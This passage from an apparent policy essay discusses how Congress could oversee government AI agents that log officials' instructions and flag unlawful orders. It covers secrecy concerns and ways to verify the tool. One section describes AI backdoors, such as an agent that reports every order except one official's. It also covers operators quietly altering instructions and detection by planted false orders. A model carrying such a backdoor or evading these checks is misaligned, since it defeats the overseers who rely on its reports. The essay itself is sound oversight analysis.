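#### Operational secrecy

Intelligence officers would worry about a log that holds every instruction in one place and a connection that carries reports out of a secure network. One careless entry in the log could get an informant killed. Foreign services might share less with an agency whose software sent reports to legislators.

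Congress could meet much of this concern by keeping the log on the agency's own network. Inspectors would read it on the premises, and only fingerprints, counts and fixed-form messages would leave. The Norwegian and Dutch services have worked for years with outsiders who search their systems. Patel notes that the American government long kept its surveillance programmes secret but has since published edited opinions from the surveillance court. The agencies could apparently reveal more than they had claimed. Some risk would remain, and Congress could reasonably exclude informants' names from the log, though this would make a few abuses harder to trace.

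#### Trust in the tool

An AI agent may mistake an exercise for a crime, or the reverse. Its operator can change its instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask how anyone could be confident that a government AI system has no "backdoors", hidden features that make it behave lawlessly under certain conditions. A backdoor could make an agent report everyone's orders except those of one particular official.

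A partial answer is to have the AI do less. An ordinary program can check whether the finding field is blank, and an outside inspector can read every line of that program. Congress could also have the cleared office plant false orders at unpredictable times, count how many warnings arrive, and tell the agency's leaders only afterwards. If an agency had quietly changed its agent's instructions, the warnings would stop. Planted orders would not show how often the agent accuses innocent people, so the office would also need to count the warnings it rejected.

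Officials might respond by giving their unlawful orders to another tool or to people. Congress could extend the logging rule to other tools. People would be slower, and running 200 false news accounts by hand would probably take dozens of them, any of whom might object or call a lawyer.
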